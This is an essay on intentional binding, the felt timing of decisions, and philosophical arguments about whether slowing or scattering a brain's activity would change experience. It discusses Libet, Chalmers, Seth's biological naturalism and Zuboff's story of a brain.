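Asking people whether they felt in control can influence their answers, so psychologists have looked for indirect measures, the most popular of which is based on time. In *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002) asked nine people to watch a clock hand that went round every 2.56 seconds and report where the hand was when something happened. In some blocks, they pressed a key when they felt like it. In others, magnetic stimulation of the motor cortex made their hand twitch, or stimulation of another area produced only a click.

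The researchers first measured how accurately people timed each event when it occurred alone. They then added a tone 250 milliseconds after the press, twitch or click and measured how far the reported times shifted. For example, people on average placed a key press 6 milliseconds late when it occurred alone and 21 milliseconds late when a tone followed, a shift of 15 milliseconds.

| First event | Shift of first event | Shift of tone | Interval after correcting for both shifts |
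|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary press | 15 ms later | 46 ms earlier | 189 ms |
| Involuntary twitch | 27 ms earlier | 31 ms later | 308 ms |
| Click only | 7 ms earlier | 8 ms earlier | 249 ms |

Haggard and colleagues used the term "intentional binding" for the apparent shortening of the interval after a voluntary press. They thought it reflected a process that links intentional actions with their effects to produce the experience of agency. The lengthening after a twitch might separate events that the person could not have caused. A general tendency to place events too early or too late can't explain these results, because it would shift the first event and the tone in the same direction. An internal clock that ran too fast or too slow can't explain them either, because it would not shorten one interval and lengthen the other.

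Another 12 people pressed a key, heard a tone 250, 450 or 650 milliseconds later, and judged when the tone occurred. When each block used only one delay, the tone seemed 97, 35 and 11 milliseconds early, respectively. When the delays varied unpredictably, it seemed 32 milliseconds early after the shortest delay and slightly late after the other two. Shorter delays and predictable delays therefore both increased binding, which resembles the effect of expected timing on touch.

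### Is intention necessary for binding?

The voluntary press differed from the twitch in that participants intended it, knew when it was coming, and knew that it caused the tone. Buehner and Humphreys (2009) tried to isolate the last of these differences in *Causal binding of actions to their effects*. Participants pressed one key in time with a first tone and another in time with a second tone 500 to 1,300 milliseconds later. In one condition, their first press caused the second tone. In the other, both tones played regardless of what they did. The presses were intentional in both conditions, but participants made the second press earlier when their first had caused the second tone, apparently because they expected that tone sooner.

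This suggests that intending a press doesn't produce binding unless people believe the press causes the tone. But the interval between the first press and the second tone was also more regular when the press caused the tone. In a follow-up without this difference, people made the first press later, closer to the tone, instead of making the second press earlier. Buehner and Humphreys interpret this as another form of binding, but the change in pattern makes the evidence less straightforward. Neither experiment could show that causal belief is enough without an intentional action, because people acted intentionally in both.

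In *Intentional binding without intentional action*, Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019) tested whether intentional binding, in which an action and its effect seem closer together in time, requires the person to act. Participants in virtual reality pressed a virtual button, watched a virtual hand press it while their own hand stayed still, or saw the button go down by itself. They then estimated the time between the button going down and a tone. The interval seemed equally short whether they pressed the button or watched the hand press it, and longer when the button moved by itself. According to a NeuroBanter blog post with the same title (2019), a follow-up found that people felt more agency when they pressed the button themselves. Binding was therefore the same in two conditions in which the sense of agency differed.

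Cai, Yang and colleagues (2024) also studied people who only watched, in *Neural correlates of an illusionary sense of agency caused by virtual reality*. Participants lay still in a scanner and saw a virtual hand press a button, followed by a tone 250 milliseconds later. One group perceived the tone as 49 milliseconds early. After controlling the hand in virtual reality for half an hour, they watched again and perceived the tone as 95 milliseconds early. The change was associated with activity in the right parietal cortex, and the researchers found no sign that movement-planning areas were involved.

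That increase is weaker evidence than it looks. Binding in a control group, who did the same tasks without seeing the hand, rose from about 73 to 89 milliseconds. The two groups therefore ended with similar binding, and their changes differed by an amount that was only just significant. The simpler finding, that watching a hand can produce binding, doesn't depend on this comparison. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how much control over the hand they reported on questionnaires, which again suggests that binding and the reported sense of agency are separate.

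In *Intentional binding*, Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024) tried to repeat Suzuki and colleagues' experiment. They ran three versions with 26 people each. The delays were 200, 400 and 800 milliseconds, averaging 467. The table gives people's average estimates.

| Version | Own press | Watched a hand press | Button moved by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delays in separate blocks | 271 ms | 335 ms | 308 ms |
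| Delays mixed | 315 ms | 351 ms | 346 ms |
| Delays mixed, recordings of own hand | 378 ms | 410 ms | 411 ms |

In every version, people gave the shortest estimates after their own presses. Their estimates were no shorter when they watched a hand than when they watched the button move alone. Wiesing and Zimmermann conclude that binding depends on intention. They suggest that less reliable hand tracking may have affected the original experiment, but they haven't tested this.

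Their result doesn't isolate intention, because people who pressed the button also felt their hand move, while those who watched did not. In *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding*, Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem by comparing voluntary movements with passive ones that were about as predictable. The interval before the outcome seemed no shorter after a voluntary movement than after a passive one, but it seemed shorter after either than after an external event. Feeling one's hand move at a predictable time could therefore explain both this result and Wiesing and Zimmermann's, though not the equal binding that Suzuki and colleagues found. It would also explain why the twitches in the original experiment had a different effect, since people couldn't predict them.

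Causing an outcome oneself may make the delay before it seem shorter than believing that someone else caused it. *The developmental profile of temporal binding* reports that children and adults judged delays to be shorter when they or an experimenter caused the outcome than when nobody did, and shortest when they caused it themselves. But this comparison doesn't show whether the additional shortening came from the intention to act or from feeling the movement.

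Binding is therefore a poor measure of the sense of agency on its own. It can occur when people only watch, and it can stay the same when their reported control changes. It also does not measure whether someone is really in control. Better evidence that timing affects the sense of agency comes from experiments that change the delay and ask people directly how much control they feel, as Ismail and Shimada did with the virtual hand.

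### Mistimed predictions in schizophrenia

Some people with schizophrenia feel that an outside force is moving their body. Their own brains are sending the commands, so they have lost the feeling of control but kept at least some of the control itself. Under the comparator model, this could happen because the brain's prediction of a movement's feedback is missing or comes at the wrong time. The normal feedback would then seem unexpected, as if someone else had caused the movement.

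In 2000, Blakemore and colleagues reported that patients who heard voices or felt that others controlled them rated their own touch about as tickly as someone else's. Patients without these symptoms, like healthy people, found their own touch less tickly. This is consistent with a fault in how the brain predicts the feeling of its own touch, but it doesn't show whether the timing of the prediction is at fault.

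Thomas Whitford and colleagues tested the timing in 2011 with 21 patients and 25 healthy people. A sound produces an electrical response in the brain after about a tenth of a second, and this response is usually smaller when people cause the sound by pressing a button. When the sound immediately followed the press, the response shrank less in the patients than in the healthy people. This difference disappeared when the researchers delayed the sound by 50 milliseconds, but returned with a delay of 100 milliseconds. The patients' predictions of the sound may therefore arrive late, at about the same time as a slightly delayed sound.

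Kilteni and colleagues' results complicate this explanation. If healthy people can partly adjust to a new delay within a few hundred taps, patients should have had plenty of time to adjust to a delay in their own brains. Perhaps they learn delays less well, or the delay varies too much from one movement to the next. Also, the experiment measured brain responses to sounds, and a smaller response doesn't by itself show that a person feels in control.

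In *Altered awareness of action in schizophrenia* (2010), Martin Voss and colleagues used binding to test whether people with schizophrenia have trouble predicting the effects of their actions. A tone followed a key press on only some trials. When the tone was likely, healthy people judged their press to be later even on trials where no tone came, so they must have been predicting it. Patients showed this shift only when the tone occurred, which suggests they relied more on what happened after the press. This fits the idea that prediction is impaired, but it bears more on whether patients predict the tone than on when their prediction arrives. Doubts about what binding measures also make it hard to say how the patients' sense of agency differed.

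### When does a decision seem to happen?

People can also say when they first felt the intention to act. In 1983, Libet and three colleagues asked people to move a hand or finger whenever they felt the urge, and to report when they first noticed it, using a fast clock. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in the brain's electrical activity that comes before voluntary movements.

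According to Wegner and Wheatley's summary of Libet's results, the readiness potential began at least 550 milliseconds before a spontaneous movement, but people reported the intention to move only about 200 milliseconds before it. The brain had apparently started to prepare the movement about 350 milliseconds before the person knew about it. Libet took this to mean that the brain begins voluntary acts unconsciously, though he thought people could still consciously stop them.

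People may still have control over an action even if the brain begins preparing it unconsciously. *Preconscious Free Will* argues that this preparation can itself be voluntary. A participant in Libet's experiment has agreed to take part, understood the instructions and decided to move at some point. The preparation carries out that decision, and the participant's own brain does the preparing. Libet's result is a bigger problem for the narrower view that the conscious urge starts the whole process.

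The readiness potential may also not mark the start of a decision to move. It is too small to see clearly on a single trial, so researchers line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average them. Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed in 2012 that this procedure can turn random fluctuations into a smooth rise. In their model, activity builds up from a weak constant input, leaks away, and varies at random. Over a short time step Δt, it changes by

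(input − leak rate × current activity) × Δt + random noise.

The person moves when the activity reaches a threshold. If the input is 0.11 and the leak rate is 0.5, the activity would settle at 0.11/0.5, or 0.22, without noise. If the threshold is 0.3, the input alone can't raise the activity enough, so the person moves only when random noise raises it to the threshold.

Because the activity changes gradually, it tends to be higher than usual just before it reaches the threshold. The average of many trials will then show a steady climb, even if no decision began at the start of it. Similarly, if you averaged a share price over the days before each new high, you would see a rise even if the price varied at random.

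Schurger and colleagues tested the model by sometimes interrupting people with a click while they waited to move, and asking them to respond to it as fast as possible. If activity is constantly fluctuating, people should respond fastest when it happens to be near the threshold at the time of the click. Recordings before the fastest responses showed a slow change resembling the readiness potential. This change began before the click, which people could not predict, so a plan to respond to the click could not have caused it.

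On this model, the decision to move at a particular moment occurs when the activity crosses the threshold, shortly before the movement and perhaps close to the time that people report. The apparent gap of 350 milliseconds would then not be between a decision and awareness of it. But the model doesn't show that the conscious intention causes the movement, because awareness might come after that point. The model also leaves much of the exact timing to chance. That seems reasonable in a task where people have no reason to move at one moment rather than another, but the model may not describe decisions such as whether to accept a job.

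### Events that change the felt time of intention

Libet's comparison also depends on whether people can say when an intention occurred. In *We infer rather than perceive the moment we decided to act* (2009), William Banks and Eve Isham played a beep 5 to 60 milliseconds after people pressed a button. The later the beep, the later people said they had decided to press the button. People who saw their hand on video with a 120-millisecond delay said they had decided 44 milliseconds later than those who saw it without the delay. Participants seem to have used the apparent time of the action to work out when they had decided.

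Hakwan Lau and colleagues found a related effect in 2007 when they applied magnetic pulses after a movement to the pre-supplementary motor area, which helps prepare movements. The pulses made the intention seem earlier and the movement seem later, even when they came 200 milliseconds after the movement.

A pulse or beep after a movement can't change when the decision was made. As with colour phi, it might change either the experience of deciding or the memory of it, and these reports can't show which. But they do show that the reported time of an intention depends on more than the neural activity before the act. So someone can misjudge when they decided and still control whether they act.

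### Recording an intention in the motor cortex

In most people, a movement follows the intention to move immediately so closely that experimenters can't easily separate the two. Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025) separated them in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, a study of a 27-year-old man whose spinal injury had left him unable to move his hands. He had 96 electrodes in the hand area of his primary motor cortex, the last stage in the cortex before commands go down the spinal cord. A computer detected when he intended to close his hand and stimulated his arm muscles to close it. Squeezing a ball produced a tone 300 milliseconds later.

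The researchers could leave out any part of this sequence. They could close his hand when he didn't intend to, or detect his intention without moving it. In each trial, he used a clock to report the time of his intention, the movement or the tone. The table gives his reported times relative to the actual movement, or to when the computer would have started it.

| What happened | Reported time of intention | Reported time of movement |
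|---|---|---|
| Intention and movement | 597 ms before | 526 ms before |
| Movement without intention | – | 355 ms before |
| Intention without movement | 796 ms before | – |

When the intention led to a movement, he reported the two as only 71 milliseconds apart. Without a movement, he reported the intention about 200 milliseconds earlier. What happened after the intention therefore affected when it seemed to occur, as in the experiments with beeps and magnetic pulses. Noel and colleagues call this a new form of binding, between intentions and actions.

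They also compared his reports with the activity of his neurons. In trials with an intention but no movement, average firing rose clearly about 14 milliseconds after the reported intention, with an uncertainty of roughly 120 milliseconds in either direction. In earlier recordings from other people, neurons in frontal areas further from the muscles changed their firing 700 to 1,500 milliseconds before the reported intention. Noel and colleagues suggest that activity builds up slowly in those areas, and that people experience an intention when it reaches the motor cortex in a form that can produce movement.

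The coincidence is less impressive because the participant judged that the tone sounded about half a second earlier than it did, and misplaced the movement in the same direction by almost as much. If his reports of intention had the same error, he experienced the intention hundreds of milliseconds after the firing began. The overall pattern of activity also carried information about his intention earlier than average firing did, since the computer's output already differed between intended and unintended movements about 1.1 seconds before the movement. The experiment therefore can't identify one moment at which neural activity became a felt intention.

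The evidence from individual neurons is also limited. The firing of 8 of the 66 neurons varied from trial to trial with the reported time of intention, compared with about three expected by chance. Noel and colleagues stress that they studied one person, whose brain may have changed after years of paralysis and practice with the implant. They did not alter the firing to test whether this changed the felt time of the intention.

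*Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which the team asked the participant whether he felt in control of his movements, something the time of an intention doesn't reveal. Activity in his motor cortex after a movement depended on whether the feedback matched what he had intended, and it varied with his ratings of control. The comparator model predicts such a link, but the recordings don't show whether the activity produced the feeling or only accompanied it.

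## Can a functional account of consciousness ignore the clock?

In the experiments on agency, a tone or a touch came early or late compared with something else, such as the movement that caused it. No one has slowed down a whole person. Suppose someone did, so that every process in the brain took a thousand times longer and nothing fell out of step. A functionalist has a simple reason to think that the person's experience would be the same. The following argument is a reconstruction from ideas that many functionalists accept:

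1. Functional organisation fixes experience, so two systems with the same organisation have the same kind of experience.
2. Uniform slowing preserves functional organisation.
3. Therefore, uniform slowing preserves experience.

The conclusion is about what the experience is like, not how long it takes. A one-second pain would last nearly 17 minutes by an outside clock, but it wouldn't feel that long, because the person's thoughts, memories and sense of time would have slowed by the same factor.

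A little mathematics shows why uniform slowing changes so little. Let x be the complete state of a brain and u its inputs, and let f be the rule that gives the speed and direction of change:

rate of change of x = f(x, u).

If we divide every rate by k and stretch the inputs by the same factor, the slowed brain at time t is in the state that the original reached at time t/k. If k is 1,000, it takes 1,000 seconds to reach the state that the original reached after one. It goes through the same states in the same order, with the same ratios between intervals. This holds for any inputs the brain might have received, so the slowed brain also keeps the original's counterfactual structure. For example, it would respond to a slowed pinprick just as the original would have responded to a normal one, only k times more slowly.

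The argument works only if "organisation" means the same thing in both premises. The table gives three possible meanings.

| What organisation includes | Does uniform slowing preserve it? | If this organisation fixes experience |
|---|---|---|
| Order only | Yes | The gaps between events could vary at random without affecting experience |
| Order and relative spacing | Yes, if the inputs slow too | Experience can depend on rhythm but not on overall speed |
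| Order and spacing in seconds | No | Experience can depend on overall speed |

If organisation includes only the order of neural events, slowing them clearly preserves it, but it is harder to believe that organisation fixes experience. If organisation also includes the intervals in seconds, that is easier to believe, but slowing changes the organisation. Both premises are most likely to be true if organisation includes order and relative spacing, but not intervals in seconds.

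### Fading and dancing qualia

The philosopher David Chalmers has given the best-known arguments that organisation fixes experience. In one, a surgeon replaces your brain cells one by one with silicon parts, each of which responds to its inputs exactly as the cell did. Your organisation stays the same, so you go on saying and doing the same things. If the finished silicon brain would have no experience, then halfway through, your experience might have partly faded, so that a ripe tomato looked dull pink. You would still call it bright red and believe it, because the states that guide your judgements would work as before. You would be thinking clearly and attending to the colour, yet be wrong about how it looked to you. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes qualia, the felt qualities of experience, would not fade.

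In the dancing qualia argument, the silicon brain has experiences, but they differ from yours, such as blue where you see red. The surgeon installs a silicon copy of one of your brain circuits next to the original, with a switch that puts one or the other in control. Each flip of the switch would change your experience of a tomato from red to blue or back while you stared at it, and you would notice nothing.

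Chalmers accepts that experience could fade gradually as the cells are replaced, but argues that the cases in between are implausible in themselves. The blog post *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* points out that he explicitly rejects reading this as a slippery-slope argument, on which replacing all the cells must be harmless because replacing one is.

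Seth objects that a person's experience can change without their experiencing a change, citing research on change blindness, in which people fail to notice changes in what they see. The post replies that people in those experiments usually weren't attending to what changed, whereas you would be looking directly at the tomato. The fading argument concerns how wrong someone could be about their present experience, so it doesn't depend on their noticing a change. Both arguments still depend on a judgement of plausibility. Someone confident that experience requires living cells may prefer to accept that people could be this wrong.

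Neither argument directly supports the conclusion about slowing. Each silicon part has to respond as fast as the cell it replaces, or it would fall out of step with its neighbours, so the speed of the brain never changes. But we can make similar arguments about speed. Suppose a brain and the room around it gradually slow to a thousandth of their normal speed. If the person's experience of colour faded along the way, they would still judge at every speed that the tomato was bright red. If switching between two speeds changed their experience of the tomato from red to blue, they wouldn't notice. Anyone persuaded by Chalmers should find these results just as implausible.

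### Could a substitute keep time with a neuron?

Other critics doubt that anyone could carry out the replacement. As Seth reports, Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 2016 that silicon parts would inevitably work differently from living ones because of metabolism, electromagnetic fields and fine-grained timing. The person's behaviour would then change too, so a change in their experience would no longer be strange.

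Rosa Cao extended this argument in 2022. One of her examples is nitric oxide, a gas that neurons use as a signal. It passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon neuron would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. As Campero and colleagues explain, Cao also thinks that a substitute would have to keep modifying itself, and that its sensitivity to chemicals would have to vary from place to place and depend on its history. Seth adds a finding by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels that some spikes seem to protect neurons from harmful by-products of their own metabolism, so the timing of those spikes depends partly on metabolism.

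The blog post on Seth's article replies that these objections don't address Chalmers's conclusion. Chalmers claims that two systems with the same organisation would have the same experience, but leaves open which materials could provide that organisation. Seth's article anticipates this kind of reply, arguing that we learn little about our world by imagining things that the laws of nature may rule out. That is a fair warning against concluding that a silicon brain is possible, but it gives no reason to think that a system with the same organisation would have a different experience.

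The slowing argument doesn't involve replacing cells, but the same details make uniform slowing harder to achieve. If spikes became a thousand times slower while nitric oxide spread and broke down at its usual speed, the gas could be gone before the next spike. Likewise, when the inputs to the two-input neuron slowed but the leak did not, the voltage from the first input was gone before the second arrived. Cooling a brain wouldn't slow everything equally, because chemical reactions generally slow more than diffusion does.

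Slowing the brain's activity would weaken the magnetic field it creates. An electric current is the amount of charge that flows per second, so if the same ions took a thousand times longer to cross a neuron's membrane, the current and its magnetic field would be a thousand times weaker. On a theory that identifies experience with the brain's electromagnetic field, slowing could weaken or abolish the experience even if all the spikes kept their order and relative spacing. Supporters of such a theory would have to say whether the strength of the field matters or only its pattern. For functionalists, the field matters only if it affects what the brain does.

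### Slowing a brain with and without its surroundings

A person who slows down together with everything around them can still catch a ball, just as Fesce's lizard could still catch its fly. Relativity provides a real example, since everything aboard a fast spacecraft, including the astronauts' brains, runs slightly slow by clocks on Earth. Observers moving at different speeds would measure different rates for the same brain, and it's hard to believe that the astronauts have a different experience for each observer, so the rate by a distant clock seems irrelevant. But a clock on board hasn't slowed relative to the astronauts, so someone could still hold that experience depends on how fast the brain works compared with, say, the vibrations of its own atoms. A better test would slow the brain's signals and surroundings but not its atoms. A computer simulation of a brain and the room around it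 could do this, if simulated brains can have experiences at all.

Now suppose that only the brain slows down. A ball thrown to someone will arrive in one second, and that person normally needs about 0.2 seconds to see it and start moving. If their brain is five times slower, the ball arrives just as their hand starts to move. If their brain is a thousand times slower, it does only as much during the ball's flight as it would normally do in a thousandth of a second. They probably wouldn't see the ball at all.

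Slowing the brain alone therefore preserves only part of its functional organisation. The brain would still respond as before to inputs slowed by the same factor, but not to real balls, faces and voices. Functionalists would expect the person's experience to change too. They can explain this change without giving absolute speed a separate role, because the inputs now arrive faster relative to the brain's processing.

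An experimenter could restore those inputs with a headset that showed everything at a thousandth of normal speed, along with bodily signals slowed to match. The slowed brain would then go through the same states as a normal brain receiving the same inputs at normal speed. A dreaming brain would need less of this input, because it generates most of what it experiences. If a dreamer's brain slowed down, the dreamer could no longer catch a ball, but that would be no reason to think the dream had changed.

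The dreamer would still need to breathe, but a brain that normally triggers a breath every four seconds would take more than an hour to trigger the next one. Unless the body slowed down too, or a machine took over the breathing, the dreamer would die, so speed matters here as a cause of staying alive.

### Seth's argument from continuous time

In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth uses time to argue that consciousness is not a form of computation. Any amount of time can pass between the steps of a Turing computation, but a living system can't pause for arbitrary lengths of time. By the second law of thermodynamics, things tend to decay into disorder, and a cell must keep using energy and repairing itself to resist this. Seth concludes that the activity of a living brain depends on continuous physical time in a way that an algorithm does not. He adds that experience seems to flow rather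 than jump from one state to the next.

This argument counts against the view that only order matters, but it is much weaker against the view that uniform slowing would make no difference. A river flowing at a tenth of its usual speed still flows, and a slowed brain would still change continuously. A cell has to repair itself at least as fast as it decays, but it would still do so if both processes slowed by the same factor. The argument therefore gives a reason to care about relative timing and perhaps continuity, but not about how many seconds a process takes. That experience seems to flow is also weak evidence that the underlying process is continuous, because a series of separate percepts could represent smooth movement too.

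### From brains to experience

Even if living brains depend on continuous time, experience might not. Seth connects the two through predictive processing, the theory that we perceive the brain's best guesses about what is causing its sensory signals. Some of these guesses are about the inside of the body, such as heart rate and blood oxygen, and Seth thinks they help keep the body alive and underlie emotions and moods. If experience consists of such guesses, it may depend on time as the living body does.

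In the academic article, Seth suggests that the felt "thickness" of the present might come from predictions that extend over time. When you listen to a melody, for example, you hear each note in relation to the one just past and the one you expect next. Such predictions would help explain why experience seems extended in time, but a slowed brain could make the same predictions at a slower pace. On a content-based account, the felt thickness depends on the times these predictions represent.

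Several researchers published replies to the article, which the blog post discusses. They address Seth's general case for biological naturalism, the view that only living things can be conscious, rather than timing in particular, but some of their points apply here too. Leonard Dung argues that Seth needs to find a feature that consciousness requires and that only living systems can have. Continuous change in time is not unique to living systems. The governor of a steam engine, one of Seth's own examples of a system that does not compute, works in continuous time and isn't alive. Its spinning balls swing outwards as the engine speeds up and close a valve. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, makes the broader point that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems.

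Matthias Michel questions whether consciousness requires the features Seth proposes, because there is no evidence that they are specific to conscious states. Bodies keep breathing and regulating themselves under general anaesthesia. An anaesthetised brain also changes continuously and repairs its cells, so depending on continuous time isn't enough for consciousness. Michel's point shows that the link lacks evidence, but this dependence could still be necessary. Oxygen, for example, is necessary for human consciousness but is also present in dreamless sleep.

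Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, distinguishes two versions of biological naturalism. On the first, computers lack some broad ability that consciousness requires. Applied to time, this would mean that a digital machine could never match, say, a frog's ability to act in a changing world. Schwitzgebel thinks this is possible but speculative, since fast computers already approximate continuous processes well. On the second, a machine could have all the relevant abilities and still lack experience because of its low-level processes. Schwitzgebel objects that this would separate consciousness from everything psychological, such as learning, planning and describing oneself, and thinks biological naturalists should have to argue for it.

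Schwitzgebel also argues that intelligent life has plausibly evolved elsewhere in many different materials, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if only our kind and a few others were conscious. A similar argument applies to speed. Suppose that a species on a very cold planet lives a hundred times more slowly than we do, in surroundings that also change slowly. Its members talk, plan and avoid injury. It would be arbitrary to deny that they are conscious just because they do these things slowly.

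Seth acknowledges in the essay that he has no knock-down argument for biological naturalism, and in the article he calls his case "not watertight". He also allows in the article that the special properties of living matter might turn out to be functional organisation at a finer level of detail. In that case, a functionalist could accept much of what he says about time and count the relevant processes as part of the functional organisation.

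Seth's distinction between simulating something and producing it raises a further objection. A weather program can calculate a week of rain in an hour without producing any rain. Likewise, a computer can represent a delay of 5 milliseconds as a number without waiting 5 milliseconds. Seth argues that we could be sure a simulated brain was conscious only if computation were enough for consciousness. A functionalist who thinks relative timing matters can agree that representing delays as numbers is not enough, because the events in the computer would themselves need the right relative spacing.

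### Computing to a deadline

Ritchie and Klein take a middle position, on which computation itself can involve time. In real-time computing, producing a result at the right moment is part of the task. A cash register and a jet's automatic landing system may both add numbers, but a sum that arrives after the plane should have levelled off is no use. Engineers distinguish three kinds of deadline:

- Missing a hard deadline makes the whole system fail.
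- A system can sometimes miss a firm deadline, but a late result is useless.
- A result becomes less useful the longer it comes after a soft deadline.

One objection is that the right time could be part of the answer, so that the task is to produce result A at time T and the computation itself remains timeless. Ritchie and Klein reply that stating when something should happen does not explain how a system reliably does it then. Another objection is that if timing counts, cost and beauty should count too. They reply that an ugly, expensive adding machine still adds correctly, whereas a real-time system that misses its deadlines performs its task incorrectly.

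Ritchie and Klein suggest that the brain may be a real-time computer, one whose computations must meet deadlines. Critics have long complained that computational theories of the mind leave out time. Ritchie and Klein think this is a reason to add deadlines to such theories, not to give up on computation. Their proposal weakens Seth's contrast between timeless computation and living brains, but only for computation in their broader sense. Their argument is about explaining what a system does, so it doesn't show that consciousness depends on deadlines.

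Most deadlines also come from the things a system interacts with. In their example of the Atari console, the processor has to keep up with the television's electron beam. If both ran at half speed, the program would still update each line in time. The game would be too slow for a normal player, but not for a player who had also slowed down. Real-time computing therefore explains why slowing only the brain disrupts what it does, but it gives no reason to think that slowing the brain and everything it interacts with would do the same.

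Deadlines within the brain seem more likely to matter for experience than deadlines set by the outside world, since failing to catch a ball doesn't make anyone unconscious. If experience requires feedback from one visual area to reach another while the second is still active, as a version of recurrent processing theory might hold, then late feedback could prevent experience. But if everything in the brain slowed by the same factor, the feedback would still arrive in time, because the activity in the second area would also last longer.

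### Does the objection rule out conscious computers?

Campero and colleagues classify 14 objections to consciousness in digital computers by whether each concerns a system's overall inputs and outputs, the steps that turn inputs into outputs, or the system's physical make-up. They also grade how much each objection would show if it were right. The table gives four examples.

| Objection | What it concerns | What would follow |
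|---|---|---|
| Physical time matters | Steps | Digital consciousness remains possible |
| Analogue processing is necessary | Steps | Digital consciousness is impossible |
| Biological complexity, including Seth's view | Physical make-up | Digital consciousness faces serious practical obstacles |
| Electromagnetic fields are necessary | Physical make-up | Digital consciousness is impossible |

The objection from time gets the mildest grade because a richer idea of computation, like Ritchie and Klein's, could answer it. Nothing about digital hardware prevents engineers from controlling when its steps occur. Campero and colleagues say that a related constraint, on the order in which a machine carries out its instructions, would threaten digital consciousness only if it proved especially hard to satisfy, and the same reasoning applies to timing.

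Their classification also helps to locate Seth's argument. If experience requires certain intervals between events, a digital machine with the right timing could meet that requirement. If it requires a process that changes continuously rather than in steps, the objection is closer to the one about analogue processing, and no digital machine could meet the requirement exactly. Campero and colleagues think the crucial question is whether the brain's analogue methods are only one way of carrying out a function or are themselves necessary for consciousness. They don't take a side, and they disagree among themselves about how strong the objections are.

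### Organisation that includes dynamics

Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, propose a version of functionalism that includes how a system changes over time. They object to the view that two systems must have the same mental states whenever the same abstract table describes their steps. Consciousness might depend on an ongoing process in which a system's states keep influencing one another, and such a table can leave that out. They propose two conditions that any computational property must meet to be relevant to consciousness:

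1. The property belongs to the system itself and does not depend on how an observer labels its states.
2. The property consists in how the system's parts constrain one another, including how they would respond if someone intervened.

Ma and Kanai illustrate the conditions with a small network that settles into stored patterns. After a slight disturbance to one unit, the network returns to the same pattern, but a larger disturbance pushes it into a different one. A lookup table could give the same outputs for the same inputs, but disturbing its internal states would not produce these effects. The network therefore meets both conditions in a minimal way, while the table fails the second. Ma and Kanai don't think the network is conscious, because they regard the conditions as necessary but not sufficient. A theory might add others, such as self-modeling or continuity over time at the relevant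 scale.

They present their view as a further constraint on Chalmers's principle, not a rejection of it. A theorist can't declare two systems the same just by choosing a convenient level of description. The system's own dynamics must determine the relevant level, and interventions must test it.

A brain that had slowed down together with its surroundings would seem to meet these conditions as well as a normal one, because its parts would influence one another in the same way, only more slowly. But if researchers tested both brains with a 10-millisecond magnetic pulse, the pulse would be far too brief, relative to the slowed brain's activity, to have the same effect. If they made the pulse last 10 seconds in the slowed brain and scaled its strength to suit, the two responses would match except in speed.

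Ma and Kanai accept that scientists have to choose which interventions to consider, and argue that the results can show that a choice was wrong. But the results won't settle whether the slowed brain has the same organisation. A theorist who measures time in seconds and one who measures it against the brain's own pace can both correctly predict how the brain will respond to either pulse. They can agree about everything the brain would do and still disagree about whether its speed is part of its organisation.

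## Could an experience survive if its neurons were separated or fired on different days?

Slowing a whole brain changes when its neurons fire but not how they affect one another. One can also imagine every neuron firing at the right moment without making any other neuron fire. The philosopher Arnold Zuboff arrived at this case by small steps in *The Story of a Brain* (1981).

### Cassander's conditions

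In the story, a young man has a disease that will destroy all of his body except his nervous system. His scientist friends keep his brain alive in a bath and use electrodes to produce the firing patterns it would have had in pleasant situations, such as looking through a hole in a frozen pond. They all believe the pattern of activity in his brain determines what he experiences. They disagree about whether the activity causes the experience or is the experience, but they think the project will work either way.

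A drunken watchman accidentally splits the brain into its two hemispheres. Someone suggests running tiny wires between the severed connections so that the halves can work together without touching. A colleague called Cassander worries that the halves might need to be close together to produce a whole-brain experience. The others reply that the hemispheres couldn't detect the separation.

Then someone points out that signals would take slightly longer to cross the wires, so they would arrive too late to stay synchronized with the rest of the brain. Radio has the same problem, so the scientists instead fit each hemisphere with an "impulse cartridge", which plays it the signals it would have received from the other half. The timing is now perfect, but neither half affects the other. Cassander objects that the scientists have given up causal connection.

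Since each half gets the right signals whatever the other is doing, the scientists see no need to synchronise them. Two laboratories can each run one half on different days. The scientists also stop caring about the direction the halves face, which Cassander calls topology.

The scientists gave up causal connection to protect the timing, and then gave up the timing as well, though they could have kept both. An electrical signal travels through 10 kilometres of ordinary wire in about 0.05 milliseconds, much less than the delay at a single synapse. If the wire had caused a longer delay, they could have slowed both hemispheres in proportion.

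Ten centuries later, billions of people want to take part, so each looks after one neuron in its own bath. They have gone back to firing the neurons in the right order and at the right times, without asking why this matters. When a neuron wears out, they replace it with another of the same type, so they no longer require the original neurons either.

### Why any crowd would do

Two men, both called Spoilar, work out what this implies. The first reasons that if one neuron can replace another, a single neuron could replace all the others of its type by firing repeatedly. He adds that a neuron can't detect when it fires relative to the others, so perhaps it needs to fire only once. One neuron of each type, firing once, would then be enough for every possible experience.

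The second Spoilar reaches a similar conclusion while keeping the timing intact. He notices that the people standing beside the baths have billions of neurons of their own, with perhaps millions of each type firing at any moment. Suppose an experience requires neurons A, B and C to fire at 0, 5 and 20 milliseconds. Somewhere in the crowd, neurons of the right types will fire at those times. A real experience would involve far more than three neurons, but the crowd has many more still. If the pattern of firing is enough for an experience, the crowd already realises the view through the ice, a toothache and every other experience.

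This conclusion undermines the reasons for believing it. The scientists learned about neurons through their own experiences, but if it is true, those experiences might belong to scattered firings in a world quite unlike the one they seem to show. Spoilar concludes that physiology undermines itself unless Cassander was at least partly right.

Zuboff doesn't say which condition to restore. Timing is not enough, because the second Spoilar kept it. Nor is proximity, because the neurons in one bystander's head are already close together. Requiring the original neurons would exclude the crowd, but it's hard to see why similar replacements wouldn't do, since living cells constantly replace their own matter. Requiring the original spatial arrangement would exclude most crowds too, but moving neurons while preserving all their connections and delays would not obviously change anything.

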